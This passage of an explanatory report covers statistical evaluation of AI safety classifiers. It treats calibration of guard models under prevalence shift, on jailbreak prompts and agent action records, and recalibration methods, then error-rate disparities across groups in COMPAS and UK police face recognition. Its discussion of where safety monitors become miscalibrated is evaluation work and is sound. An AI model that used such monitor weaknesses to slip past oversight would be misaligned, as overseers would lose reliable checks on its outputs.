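Scores can also become wrong as probabilities while the AUC stays the same. Dividing the original scores by ten leaves the outputs in the same order, so the AUC stays at 0.83, but 60% of the outputs that now score 0.08 are harmful. Any change that preserves the order of the scores leaves the AUC unchanged, so a high AUC on new data is no evidence that the probabilities are right.

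Lek and colleagues found a milder version of this gap in real guards. Qwen3Guard 8B ranked outputs best on average of the 13 guards, but its average ECE was 13.8%. Llama Guard 3 ranked outputs less well but had a lower ECE of 9.5%. The researchers' own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest ECE at 8.8%.

### When prevalence changes

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an output with a given score is harmful are:

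odds of harm = prevalence odds × likelihood ratio

The prevalence odds are the prevalence divided by 1 minus the prevalence. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which harmful outputs receive a given score divided by the rate at which harmless outputs receive it.

Suppose a score of 0.80 is calibrated on data where half the outputs are harmful. The odds of harm are 0.80/0.20 = 4 and the prevalence odds are 1, so the likelihood ratio is 4. If prevalence falls to 5%, the prevalence odds become 1/19. The odds of harm are then 4/19, which is a probability of 4/23, or 17%. An output would then need an original score of about 0.987 to have an 80% chance of being harmful. If a provider kept its old threshold, most of the outputs it blocked with scores near 0.80 would be harmless.

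The general rule is:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

This adjustment is valid only if the scores were calibrated at the old prevalence, the team knows the new prevalence, and the distribution of scores within each group, harmful and harmless, is unchanged. The last condition holds under pure label shift. Lek and colleagues calculate LLaDA-Guard's probabilities on the assumption that harmful and harmless text are equally common. To use them where 5% of text is harmful, a team would subtract ln 19, about 2.9, from the log-odds.

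A team without new labels can estimate the new prevalence from the scores. It guesses a prevalence, adjusts the scores, takes their average as the next guess and repeats until the guess stops changing. Afrin and Shihab tested this method on graders that estimate whether an answer is correct. When they simulated pure label shift, the method improved the average Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, while using the true prevalence gave 0.173. Real changes of task, such as from mathematics to summarization, alter much more than how common each label is, and on these the method made the average Brier score worse than no adjustment.

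The adjustment fails completely under concept shift. In an example from Afrin and Shihab, half the cases have a score of 0.25 and half have 0.75, and both scores are calibrated. Then the correct labels change, so that 75% of the first half and 25% of the second are positive. Prevalence is still 50%, so the formula multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves the scores unchanged, although each is now off by 0.50. A rewritten safety policy would rarely reverse labels this neatly, but it could change the meaning of some scores and not others, which no single prevalence factor would fix.

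### Guard models under attack and on unfamiliar responses

The main study of guard calibration is *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024). It tested nine open guards on 12 public datasets, including ToxicChat, BeaverTails and XSTest. The guards included WildGuard, two HarmBench classifiers and three versions of Llama Guard. Average ECE ranged from 14% to 29% on prompts and from 11% to 28% on responses. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a confidence of 90% to 100%, well above their accuracy.

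The same guard's measured calibration could also vary widely between datasets. Llama Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 9% on OpenAI's moderation data and 68% on HarmBench's prompts. The 68% figure exaggerates the problem because all of HarmBench's prompts are harmful. The true rate of harm is therefore 100% at every score, so even a guard that was perfectly calibrated on mixed traffic would look miscalibrated there.

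Liu and colleagues then tested the guards on jailbreak prompts. WildGuard had an excellent F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%, and the figures suggest that most of this calibration error came from underconfidence. They compared each guard's confidence in its verdicts with how often those verdicts were right. Overconfidence can't contribute more to this kind of ECE than the guard's error rate, which is at most about 13% given an F1 of 92.8%. If both figures describe the same verdicts, at least 21 points of the ECE must come from verdicts that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied. Lowering its confidence, the usual fix for overconfidence, would make the calibration of those verdicts worse.

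Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the responses. Across ten models, WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9% on Qwen's responses to 37% on Koala's. Some of this spread is probably chance, because splitting the data by model leaves fewer responses in each group. Liu and colleagues suspect that guards trained on one model's responses learn patterns specific to that model.

Another cause is that guards react to the prompt when they should be grading the response. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of Llama Guard a blank response. The average probability of "safe" was 62% to 63% after a safe prompt but only 16% to 29% after an unsafe one. Lek and colleagues found the same fault when they paired each of 250 safe responses with both a safe and an unsafe prompt. Qwen3Guard, a newer guard, called the response unsafe 42 percentage points more often after the unsafe prompt. ShieldGemma, which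 has a separate template for grading responses, showed no increase. This fault could easily distort comparisons over time. If a newer model refuses more harmful requests, a guard that reacts to the prompt will assign many of those refusals too high a probability of "unsafe".

### Evidence since 2019

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019), the standard early reference, tested classifiers, none of them modern language models, on images, text and advertising data. Calibration generally got worse as the data moved further from the training set, and good calibration on familiar data did not reliably predict good calibration on shifted data.

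Later work has reached similar conclusions with language models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a method that was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the model's raw token probabilities after a shift between mathematics tasks. Some training methods reduce this loss of calibration. *CALIBER* (2026) improved calibration on two unfamiliar sets of questions, though visible errors remained.

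The most relevant new evidence for safety graders concerns changes of format. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on records of agents' actions and on requests that came with a custom safety policy. The smallest Qwen3Guard had an ECE between 2% and 9% on ordinary prompts and responses, but between 40% and 49% on the three unfamiliar benchmarks. PolicyGuard, built to detect policy violations, had an ECE of 8% and 15% on the two policy benchmarks and 45% on the agent records. A company that uses a chat guard to monitor agents therefore shouldn't assume that the guard's scores stay calibrated.

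Classifiers that read a model's internal activations can be well calibrated on data similar to their training data. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) trained such classifiers on 64 sentences to detect toxic text and found an expected calibration error of 2.5% to 4.9% on 600 other comments. Those comments came from the same dataset, so the result doesn't show whether the classifiers stay calibrated on new topics or attacks.

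The exact figures should be read with some caution. Pham and colleagues report an ECE of 4.5% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's moderation data, while Lek and colleagues report 28.8%. Lek and colleagues used the guard's "strict" mode, which counts borderline content as unsafe, and this may explain part of the difference. Both teams also built their own guard, which performed best on average in their tests. Neither team measured calibration for the largest commercial models. Pham and colleagues say the providers of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not supply the necessary probabilities.

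Testers can instead ask a commercial model to state a probability. Afrin and Shihab asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how likely answers to 320 tasks were to be correct. Its Brier score was 0.232, much better than the 0.414 average of eight small open models. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25, so Claude did only slightly better than that baseline, and the small models did much worse on average. These probabilities were about correctness, and stated probabilities of harm could be more or less accurate.

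### Recalibrating with later labels

Recalibration replaces each score with a corrected one. More flexible methods can fix more kinds of error but need more labels from the new data. The label counts below are rough guides for data where both harmful and harmless outputs are common.

| Method | What it does | Later labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence adjustment | Shifts all log-odds by an amount calculated from prevalence | None, if the new prevalence is known |
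| Intercept update | Shifts all log-odds by a fitted amount | Dozens |
| Temperature scaling | Divides all log-odds by a fitted number *T* | Dozens |
| Intercept and slope update | Shifts and stretches the log-odds | Dozens to hundreds |
| Isotonic regression | Fits any set of steps that never fall as the score rises | Hundreds to thousands |
| Multicalibration | Corrects scores separately within many groups | Hundreds or more per group |

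Temperature scaling is popular because it has only one number to fit. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.67 and a score of 0.20 becomes 0.33. But it can never move a score across 0.5, so it can't correct the score of 0.80 that corresponds to a 17% probability at the new prevalence. Updating the intercept can correct that score and also requires fitting only one number, but it can't fix scores that are too extreme in both directions. Updating both the intercept and the slope, also known as Platt scaling, can correct both errors.

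Isotonic regression can correct a curved calibration error that a straight-line adjustment can't. It merges neighbouring scores into steps so that the observed share of harm never falls as the score rises. With few labels, those steps mostly reflect chance. Landesberg and Narayan calibrate their judge this way. Their transport test checks only the average error, so passing it establishes the weakest grade of calibration.

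Multicalibration aims to make scores match the observed rate of harm within many groups, such as languages, topics and target models, which may overlap. The algorithm finds a group and a range of scores where the average score differs from the observed rate, corrects those scores, and repeats until no large gap remains. If the mix of languages changes but the rate of harm at each score stays the same within each language, the scores stay calibrated. The method can't ensure calibration for groups that nobody defined or that have almost no labels. With 100 labels in each of ten score ranges, one group needs 1,000 labels, although a labelled output counts towards every group it belongs to.

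When harm is rare, the precision of the correction depends more on the number of harmful cases than on the total sample size. A random sample of 1,000 outputs at 1% prevalence contains about ten harmful ones. The standard error of a fitted intercept is then at least 0.32, so the 95% interval for the corrected odds extends by nearly a factor of two in each direction. Teams can find more harmful cases by sampling more high-scoring outputs, as long as they weight the results when they fit the correction.

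Afrin and Shihab compared several of these methods by fitting a correction on one type of task and applying it to another. Their main experiment covered 448 such transfers across eight small graders and eight types of task. They also tried fitting the correction on 16 labels from the new task.

| Method | Labels from the new task | Average change in Brier score | Transfers where it made the score worse |
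|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Intercept and slope | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | 0 | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |
| Intercept and slope | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |

The best method lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25, so much of the gain may have come from removing misplaced confidence. Corrections from old tasks were riskier for better graders. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an intercept and slope from another task worsened the Brier score by 0.052, while fitting them on 16 new labels improved it by the same amount. That comparison covers only one frontier model and 40 items per task.

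Guards show a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on XSTest and used it on every other dataset. On responses, this lowered the average ECE for eight of nine guards, by at most 3.3 points, and raised it for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated. On prompts, it barely changed ECE for most guards. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels and corrects for the guard's verdict on an empty input. This helped five of six guards slightly on prompts, but on responses it raised MD-Judge's ECE from 11% to 33%.

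Pham and colleagues reduced their guard's average ECE on the three unfamiliar benchmarks from 30% to 18% by fitting a temperature on familiar formats. A training method that penalizes confidence when the guard is unreliable on other versions of the same case reduced the average to 8%. Recalibrating with old data is therefore worth trying, but it is a poor substitute for even a few new labels.

### Testing a recalibration

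Recalibrated scores nearly always look good on the labels used to fit the correction. A team should therefore split its later labels, choosing and fitting the correction on one part and measuring the Brier score and log loss on the other. The held-out part needs the same precautions against leakage as any other test data.

Reusing labels can also create a false warning sign. Afrin and Shihab tested whether a large difference in accuracy between two tasks predicts that a correction will transfer badly. The correlation was 0.44 when both measurements used the same labels, but it fell to 0.25 with separate labels, with an interval that included zero.

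Comparing the average score with the prevalence is an easy way to find some calibration failures. Ignoring sampling error, the average gap between scores and true frequencies is at least as large as the difference between these two numbers. In the 1,000-output example, the average score is 0.24 and the prevalence is 16%, a difference of 8 points, so the scores cannot be calibrated. A difference of zero would be only weak evidence of calibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Afrin and Shihab turned this comparison into a formal test that allows for sampling error. In simulations, it detected none of the badly calibrated graders with 256 labels per task and only 13% of them with 1,024. Most teams would benefit more from using the labels to fit a new correction.

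After recalibrating the scores, the team should also test the decisions that depend on them, including any threshold chosen for the old scores. In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, graders accepted an answer only if its score was at least 0.5. A correction fitted on other tasks pushed many scores below this threshold. The share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average decision loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

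### Scores when raters disagree

The discussion so far has assumed that every output has one correct label. When raters disagree, a score of 0.60 could mean the probability that a panel's majority will call the output harmful, or the share of all raters who would. If 60% of a large population considers a comment harmful, the majority of a random panel of five will call it harmful 68% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. A grader that correctly gives the share will therefore look underconfident when tested against majority labels from a large panel.

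A team that wants the score to give the share of raters who call an output harmful can define calibration to mean that, across all outputs scored 0.60, 60% of ratings are "harmful". Scores can meet this definition and still be wrong about individual outputs. Every rater might call half of those outputs harmful, while only 20% of raters call each of the others harmful. The ratings would average 60% "harmful", but the score would be off by 0.40 for every output.

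The Brier score can detect this. Let *s* be an output's score, *p* the share of raters who would call it harmful, and *y* one random rater's answer, coded as 1 or 0. The expected squared error is:

E(*s* − *y*)² = (*s* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term measures the raters' disagreement and is the same for every grader. With enough outputs, one random rating per output is therefore enough to compare two graders on the same outputs. To measure how far the scores are from the shares, a team needs two independent ratings per output, *y*₁ and *y*₂. The average of (*s* − *y*₁)(*s* − *y*₂) estimates (*s* − *p*)², because the raters' independent variation cancels. In the example, this average would be 0.16, even though the average rating matches the score.

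The share also depends on who the raters are and what they are asked. In the earlier example of two groups with different views of harm, the correct score would be 0.38 or 0.56, depending on the mix of raters. A company that moves its rating work to another country may therefore have to recalibrate even if its users and models stay the same. Asking raters to choose one label can also give a different share from asking them for every label they find reasonable. Anyone who publishes such a score should state the rater population and the question it refers to. The person using it still has to decide how high the share must be to block an output.

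## How can errors across groups of people be compared over time?

A grader can be accurate overall and still make more mistakes about some people than others. Suppose a content filter wrongly blocks 4% of harmless messages from group A and 2% of those from group B. After an update, it wrongly blocks 3% from each group, and the company announces that it has removed the disparity. Whether that claim is correct depends on how the company measures the gap, how many messages it checked, what the messages were about and who judged them harmless.

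### Ratios and differences

The false positive rate ratio is group A's false positive rate divided by group B's, and the difference is A's rate minus B's. For example, if A's rate is 4% and B's is 2%, and the two rates later become equal, the ratio falls from 2 to 1 and the difference falls from two percentage points to zero. Testers can calculate the same two measures for false negative rates.

The ratio and the difference can move in opposite directions:

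| | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10% | 5% | 2.0 | 5 points |
| June | 2% | 0.5% | 4.0 | 1.5 points |

For every 100,000 harmless messages from each group, the filter wrongly blocked 5,000 more from group A than from group B in January, and 1,500 more in June. But A's share of the wrongful blocks rose from 67% to 80%. The rate of wrongful blocks fell for both groups, but it fell proportionally more for B.

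The ratio also depends on whether testers count errors or successes. If the filter misses 2% of the harmful messages aimed at one group and 1% of those aimed at another, the ratio of miss rates is 2.0, but the ratio of catch rates (98% and 99%) is 0.99. If a company publishes the number of errors and cases for each group, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

### Testing whether a gap has closed

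Suppose the company's figures come from these counts of harmless messages:

| | Group A wrongly blocked | Group B wrongly blocked | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 40 of 1,000 | 10 of 500 | 2.0 | 1.01 to 3.97 |
| After the update | 30 of 1,000 | 15 of 500 | 1.0 | 0.54 to 1.84 |

A ratio can't fall below zero but can rise without limit, so statisticians calculate its interval on a logarithmic scale. If the filter wrongly blocks *a* of *n*_A messages in one group and *b* of *n*_B in the other, then approximately:

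standard error of ln(ratio) = √(1/*a* − 1/*n*_A + 1/*b* − 1/*n*_B)

95% interval = ratio × e^(±1.96 × standard error)

Before the update, the standard error is 0.35. About four-fifths of the variance comes from group B, which had only 10 false positives, so checking another thousand messages from group A would barely narrow the interval.

The first interval excludes 1 and the second includes it, and it is tempting to conclude that the gap was real and has gone. But that compares each ratio with 1, when the company's claim is about the change between them. The test for a change is:

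*z* = (ln *R*_after − ln *R*_before) / √(SE²_before + SE²_after) = −0.69 / 0.47 ≈ −1.5

The new ratio is half the old one, with an interval from 0.20 to 1.25 times the old one, so the gap may have closed, stayed the same or widened slightly. If the true ratio had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a change at least this large about 14% of the time. The difference fell by 2.0 points with a standard error of 1.3, which supports the same conclusion. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the ratio, the company would need about 3.6 times as many messages from each group in each period.

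Even if the gap did close, only half of the change was an improvement, because A's false positive rate fell by a point while B's rose by a point.

A company that wants to claim equality should choose an acceptable range for the ratio in advance, such as 0.8 to 1.25, and show that the whole interval around the measured ratio lies inside it. An interval that includes 1 is not enough, because a small enough sample will nearly always produce one. At a false positive rate of 3%, fitting the interval inside 0.8 to 1.25 requires about 5,000 harmless messages from each group, even if the measured ratio is exactly 1.

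Testers who compare dialects or languages can use fewer messages if they write each one in both versions. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 30 of 1,000 harmless messages in both versions, 10 only in standard English and 30 only in the dialect. The error rates are 4% and 6%, so the ratio is 1.5. For paired data, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(40 / (40 × 60)) = 0.13, where the numerator is the number of messages on which the two versions differ and the denominator is the product of the two error totals. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.16 to 1.93. Two separate samples of 1,000 with the same error rates would give 1.02 to 2.22. Someone who speaks the dialect has to check that each pair means the same thing, because a translation can turn a harmless message into a rude one.

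### When the mix of cases changes

The ratio of two groups' error rates can change even if the filter treats each kind of message as before. Suppose it wrongly blocks 10% of harmless medical messages and 2% of other harmless messages, whoever sends them. At first, a quarter of A's harmless messages are medical and none of B's are. A's overall rate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%, and B's is 2%. Later, an eighth of each group's harmless messages are medical, and both rates are 3%. These rates match the worked example, so the change there could have occurred even if the update had no effect on the filter.

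Testers can check for this by comparing the groups on the same type of message. Among non-medical messages, both groups have a rate of 2% in both periods. When there are several types of message, testers can reweight both groups' results to the same mix of types, which statisticians call direct standardisation. Like importance weighting, this fails if a group has no messages of some type, as it does here because B sent no medical messages in the first period.

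The adjusted ratio measures whether the filter treats similar messages alike. The unadjusted ratio is still needed because it measures how unevenly the blocking falls on the two groups. Even if A's members write about medicine more often because they are ill more often, the filter blocked twice as large a share of their harmless messages.

### Thresholds, small counts and overlapping groups

Changing the threshold also changes the ratio. Suppose the scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve in each group, with the same spread, but A's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher. The thresholds in this table are in standard deviations above B's average:

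| Threshold | A's false positive rate | B's false positive rate | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.2% | 15.9% | 1.5 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 4.5% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.35% | 0.13% | 2.6 | 0.2 |

A stricter threshold lowers the error rate for both groups but makes the ratio between the two rates worse. Ratios from different years are therefore comparable only if testers use the same threshold each year or report the ratio at several thresholds.

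A recent test of British police software shows how much the threshold can matter. UK police search the Police National Database for faces that match a picture of an unknown person, such as one from a security camera. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the algorithm the police used, made by Cognitec, on photographs of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody images. Some searches were for people who had no photograph in the test database, so any match was false.

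| Group | Searches with a false match, threshold 0.8 | True matches found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |
| White | 0.04% | 91% |

The stricter setting of 0.9 removed that disparity by producing no false matches in any group, but it missed 13% of the true matches for Black people and 2% of those for Asian people. Police had a reason to prefer a looser setting. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, forces successfully argued against a measure that reduced the bias, because it produced fewer potential suspects.

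The false match rate for Black people at 0.8 was about 140 times the rate for White people, but that ratio should be quoted with its uncertainty. If the 3,914 searches for people outside the database were spread evenly over the volunteers, about 1,640 were for White people, and a false match rate of 0.04% means roughly one false match among them. One false match is compatible with an expected number from 0.03 to 5.6. Even at 5.6, the ratio would be about 16, so the disparity is large, but its size is almost unknown.

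Sex and ethnicity also interact. The false match rate was 2.5 times as high for women as for men overall (3.8% against 1.5%), but about 25 times as high for Black women as for Black men (9.9% against 0.4%). Checking each characteristic separately can miss such a gap entirely. For example, a filter might err on 10% of cases for Black women and White men, but never for Black men or White women. If all four groups are the same size, the error rate is 5% for women, men, Black people and White people alike.

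Overlapping groups are small, though. The study included 60 Black women, with about ten searches each. If the results of each woman's searches had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the 9.9% figure would run from about 4% to 16%, compared with 7% to 12% if every search were independent.

Splitting people into more groups also produces more chance differences. *FRTE Demographics*, from the US standards institute NIST, compares false match rates for up to 50 combinations of region of birth, age and sex. Fifty groups form 1,225 pairs. If all the true rates were equal and a tester compared every pair at the usual 5% level, about 61 pairs would look significantly different. A tester can reduce this number by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison or by choosing a few important comparisons in advance. The National Physical Laboratory used the 5% level throughout and considered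 stricter methods unnecessary. A stricter method would hardly affect the finding of a gap between Black and White people, because a difference of roughly 60 false matches against one would be significant under any reasonable test.

The ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's is especially sensitive to chance. Suppose 20 groups all have an underlying false positive rate of 3%, and testers check 500 harmless messages from each. The worst measured rate will typically be nearly three times the best. NIST also reports the worst rate divided by the average rate, using both the ordinary average and the geometric mean. These two ratios are less sensitive to one very low rate, although the geometric mean is zero, and its ratio undefined, if any group has no errors. All three ratios can rise even when no group is worse off. If four groups have rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 8%, and one of the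 1% groups improves to 0.1%, the ratio of worst to best jumps from 8 to 80.

Having too few errors can also hide a disparity. Before the Cognitec test, the laboratory had tested NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police use. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that NeoFace produced eight false positives at thresholds of 0.60 to 0.62, with no statistically significant bias. With two groups of equal size, eight false positives would be significant only if all of them fell in one group, since a split of seven to one or worse would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Computer Weekly reports that at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, where false positives were more common, significantly more Black people than Asian or White people had a false positive. The same imbalance may well have existed at 0.60, where there were too few errors to detect it.

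The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so a system can pass more easily when the test is smaller.

### The COMPAS dispute

All these comparisons assume that people have agreed which error rates should be equal. The best-known dispute over this concerns COMPAS, Northpointe's program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of people awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, with whether police arrested them for a new offence within two years. It treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending.

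| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, score above 4 | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rearrested, score of 4 or below | 532 | 461 |
| Not rearrested, score above 4 | 805 | 349 |
| Not rearrested, score of 4 or below | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Prevalence of rearrest | 51% | 39% |

Among people whom police did not rearrest, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as White defendants to have a score above 4, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 2.1. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as positive, the ratio rose to about three.

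Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that precision is the same in each group. A score above 4 was correct about 60% of the time for both groups. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel independently analysed ProPublica's data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race. Replying to Northpointe, ProPublica accepted that precision was about equal but objected that the errors still affected the two groups very differently.

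Both sides had calculated correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why their figures could not both be equal across groups. Precision fixes the number of false positives for each true positive, at (1 − precision)/precision. The number of true positives is the number of reoffenders multiplied by the sensitivity, which is 1 minus the false negative rate. Dividing the false positives by the number of people who do not reoffend gives:

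false positive rate = [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different prevalences, their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are tools that produce no false positives or flag nobody.

The identity also splits ProPublica's ratio of 1.91 into three factors: 1.63 from the difference in prevalence, 1.38 from the program's higher sensitivity for Black defendants, and 0.85 from its slightly higher precision for them. Most of the ratio therefore follows from prevalence.

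At least one measure of accuracy must differ between the groups, but the mathematics does not determine which. If a tool had a precision of 60% and a false positive rate of 23% in both groups, it would flag about 33% of Black reoffenders and 54% of White ones. A county could prefer that to the actual pattern, depending on how it uses the scores. A judge who wants to know how likely someone with a high score is to be arrested again needs the precision, while a defendant who will never reoffend is more concerned with the false positive rate.

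Chouldechova calculates how a gap in false positive rates affects sentencing when a high score leads to a harsher penalty. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the group with the higher false positive rate receives an average extra penalty equal to the difference in rates multiplied by the penalty a high score adds. If a high score added a year in prison, the difference of 0.21 would mean that Black defendants who were not going to be rearrested would serve 0.21 × 12, or about 2.6 months, more on average than White defendants who were not going to be rearrested. She adds that fairness is a social and ethical concept that no statistical criterion can settle alone.

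### Labels that create or hide a gap

New arrests are an imperfect measure of new crimes, because police never find out about many crimes and arrest some people who have committed none. ProPublica itself quotes an earlier study's warning that bias in the justice system may distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. If this distortion differs between groups, it can make their error rates appear to differ when they don't.

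Suppose two groups each contain 400 people who reoffend and 600 who do not. In both groups, a tool flags 70% of the reoffenders and 20% of the others, so the true ratio of the groups' false positive rates is 1. Police arrest 90% of the reoffenders in group A and 60% in group B, regardless of their scores, and arrest nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders whom police never arrest | 40 | 160 |
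| People who count as non-reoffenders | 640 | 760 |
| Flagged people among them | 148 | 232 |
| Measured false positive rate | 23% | 31% |
| Measured precision (true value 70%) | 63% | 42% |

The measured ratio of B to A is 1.3. The tool seems harsher towards B, which police watch less closely, because B's undetected reoffenders count as false positives. If police later arrest 90% of reoffenders in both groups, the ratio will fall to 1 and the tool will appear to have become fairer.

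For COMPAS, this kind of error would make ProPublica's ratio of 1.9 too low if police overlook more crime by White defendants, because more of the White defendants counted as false positives would in fact have reoffended. The same error weakens Northpointe's defence, since equal precision in predicting arrests doesn't establish equal precision in predicting crimes. Neither side can work out the size of the error from arrest records alone.

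Label errors can also hide a gap between groups, which is the greater danger for safety classifiers trained on human ratings. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 150 of 1,000 harmless posts in a dialect and 50 of 1,000 in standard English, so the true ratio of false positive rates is 3. Raters who don't know the dialect also mislabel 100 of those 150 posts as toxic. The test then counts 50 false positives among 900 harmless dialect posts, or 5.6%, against 5.0% for standard English. The classifier passes because the measured ratio is only 1.1.

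Raters who speak the dialect could relabel a random sample of the posts. Adding more raters from the original pool would not help. If the dialect speakers and the original raters still disagree after discussing the posts, testers should report the ratio under each panel's labels.

### Does fairness carry over to another population?

Which gaps between groups carry over depends on what changes. If only prevalence changes within each group, the ratios between groups' error rates carry over, but precision does not. An error in ProPublica's data illustrates this. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset contained too many reoffenders, which inflated the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely affected the false positive and false negative rates but substantially changed precision. With ProPublica's overall error rates, Chouldechova's identity gives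 a precision of 61% at the inflated prevalence and about 52% at the corrected one.

Predictive parity can therefore disappear even if the tool doesn't change. If the rearrest rate for Black defendants fell from 51% to 39%, the same as for White defendants, and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 63% to 51% for Black defendants and remain 59% for White defendants. The false positive ratio would still be 1.9.

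A change in the kinds of case has the opposite effect. Scores that are calibrated within each group can stay calibrated while the error rates move. Equal error rates may also have depended on errors that cancelled. Suppose a filter has these false positive rates:

| | Medical messages | Other messages |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 2% |
| Group B | 6% | 6% |

In a country where half of each group's harmless messages are medical, both groups have an overall error rate of 6%. Where a tenth are medical, A's rate is 2.8% and B's is still 6%, so the ratio of A's rate to B's is about 0.5. Where nine-tenths are medical, the ratio is about 1.5. As long as both groups have the same mix of messages and the rates within each type stay the same, the overall ratio lies between the lowest and highest ratios for single types, here 0.33 and 1.67. If testers publish the ratio for each type, users in another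 country can estimate their own overall ratio.

Face recognition has another problem, because its error rates depend on who else is in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example with a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The algorithm in the example wrongly matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never confuses a woman with a man. A search for a woman who is not in the database then produces a false match about 20% of the time, and a search for a man who is not in it 0.8% of the time, a ratio of 25. If the database held 2,000 women and 98,000 men, the same algorithm's rates would be about 2% and 1%, a ratio of 2.

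NIST therefore warns that its table of false positives in database searches doesn't generalise to other databases. On NIST's own database, one algorithm had a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women, so group size can explain only a small part of the ratio. In another of NIST's examples, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The choice of algorithm matters a great deal, and so does the version. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police were still using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the company was already selling 5.9.

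The UK government has since bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found a range of thresholds at which the algorithm made no errors for any group. This is much better than Cognitec's result, but the test database was small. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test, the police database holds about 19 million images, roughly 106 times as many as the test used. By the rule of three, finding no false matches in 3,914 searches is compatible with a false match rate of up to 0.08%. If every additional image brought the same independent chance of a false match, a rate of 0.08% in the test would be about 8% on the police database. NIST notes that some algorithms keep their false positive rate stable as the database grows, so police would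 have to test this one at full size to see whether it does the same.

The photographs also differ, because police often search with stills from security cameras, while most of the laboratory's pictures of its volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, were clear. At a stricter threshold that found 95% of true matches overall, the Idemia algorithm missed 7.5% of true matches for Black people and 2.6% for Asian people. If poor images lower the scores of true matches, a similar gap could appear at the recommended settings.

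Thresholds don't carry over between products either. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports a complaint by the campaign group Big Brother Watch about Essex Police. The force had said it would set its system to "0.6 or above" to equalise false positives between groups, but that figure came from the laboratory's test of NeoFace, and Essex uses a system from Corsight. Each developer defines its own scale of scores, so 0.6 on one product need not be equivalent to 0.6 on another.

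The National Physical Laboratory (2026) later tested the Corsight system, again with the dataset it had collected in 2022. Essex Police's *LFR Understanding the Results* (2026) points out that reusing the same people makes the algorithms easier to compare. But it adds no evidence about anyone else, so if the 60 Black women in that dataset are unusually easy or hard to recognise, all the tests will share the resulting error. Testing a new sample of volunteers would provide more evidence about whether the results transfer than testing another algorithm on the old sample.

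Records from actual use would be even more informative if anyone kept them in a suitable form. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches by March 2026. Calculating an error ratio would also require knowing how many searches police made for each group and how many false matches went undiscovered.

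## How does the choice of comparison change the verdict?

A claim that an AI system is "safer" is incomplete unless it names what the system is being compared with. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in 3% of test conversations. Its previous version did so in 5%, the best rival chatbot in 2%, and nurses on a telephone advice line in 1%. Among people who looked up their symptoms without using AI, 8% reached a dangerous conclusion. A developer who calls the new chatbot safer than its previous version and a critic who calls it more dangerous than a nurse are both right.

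Each comparator stands for a counterfactual, meaning what would happen if people did not use the new system:

| Comparator | What would happen otherwise | Usual dispute |
|---|---|---|
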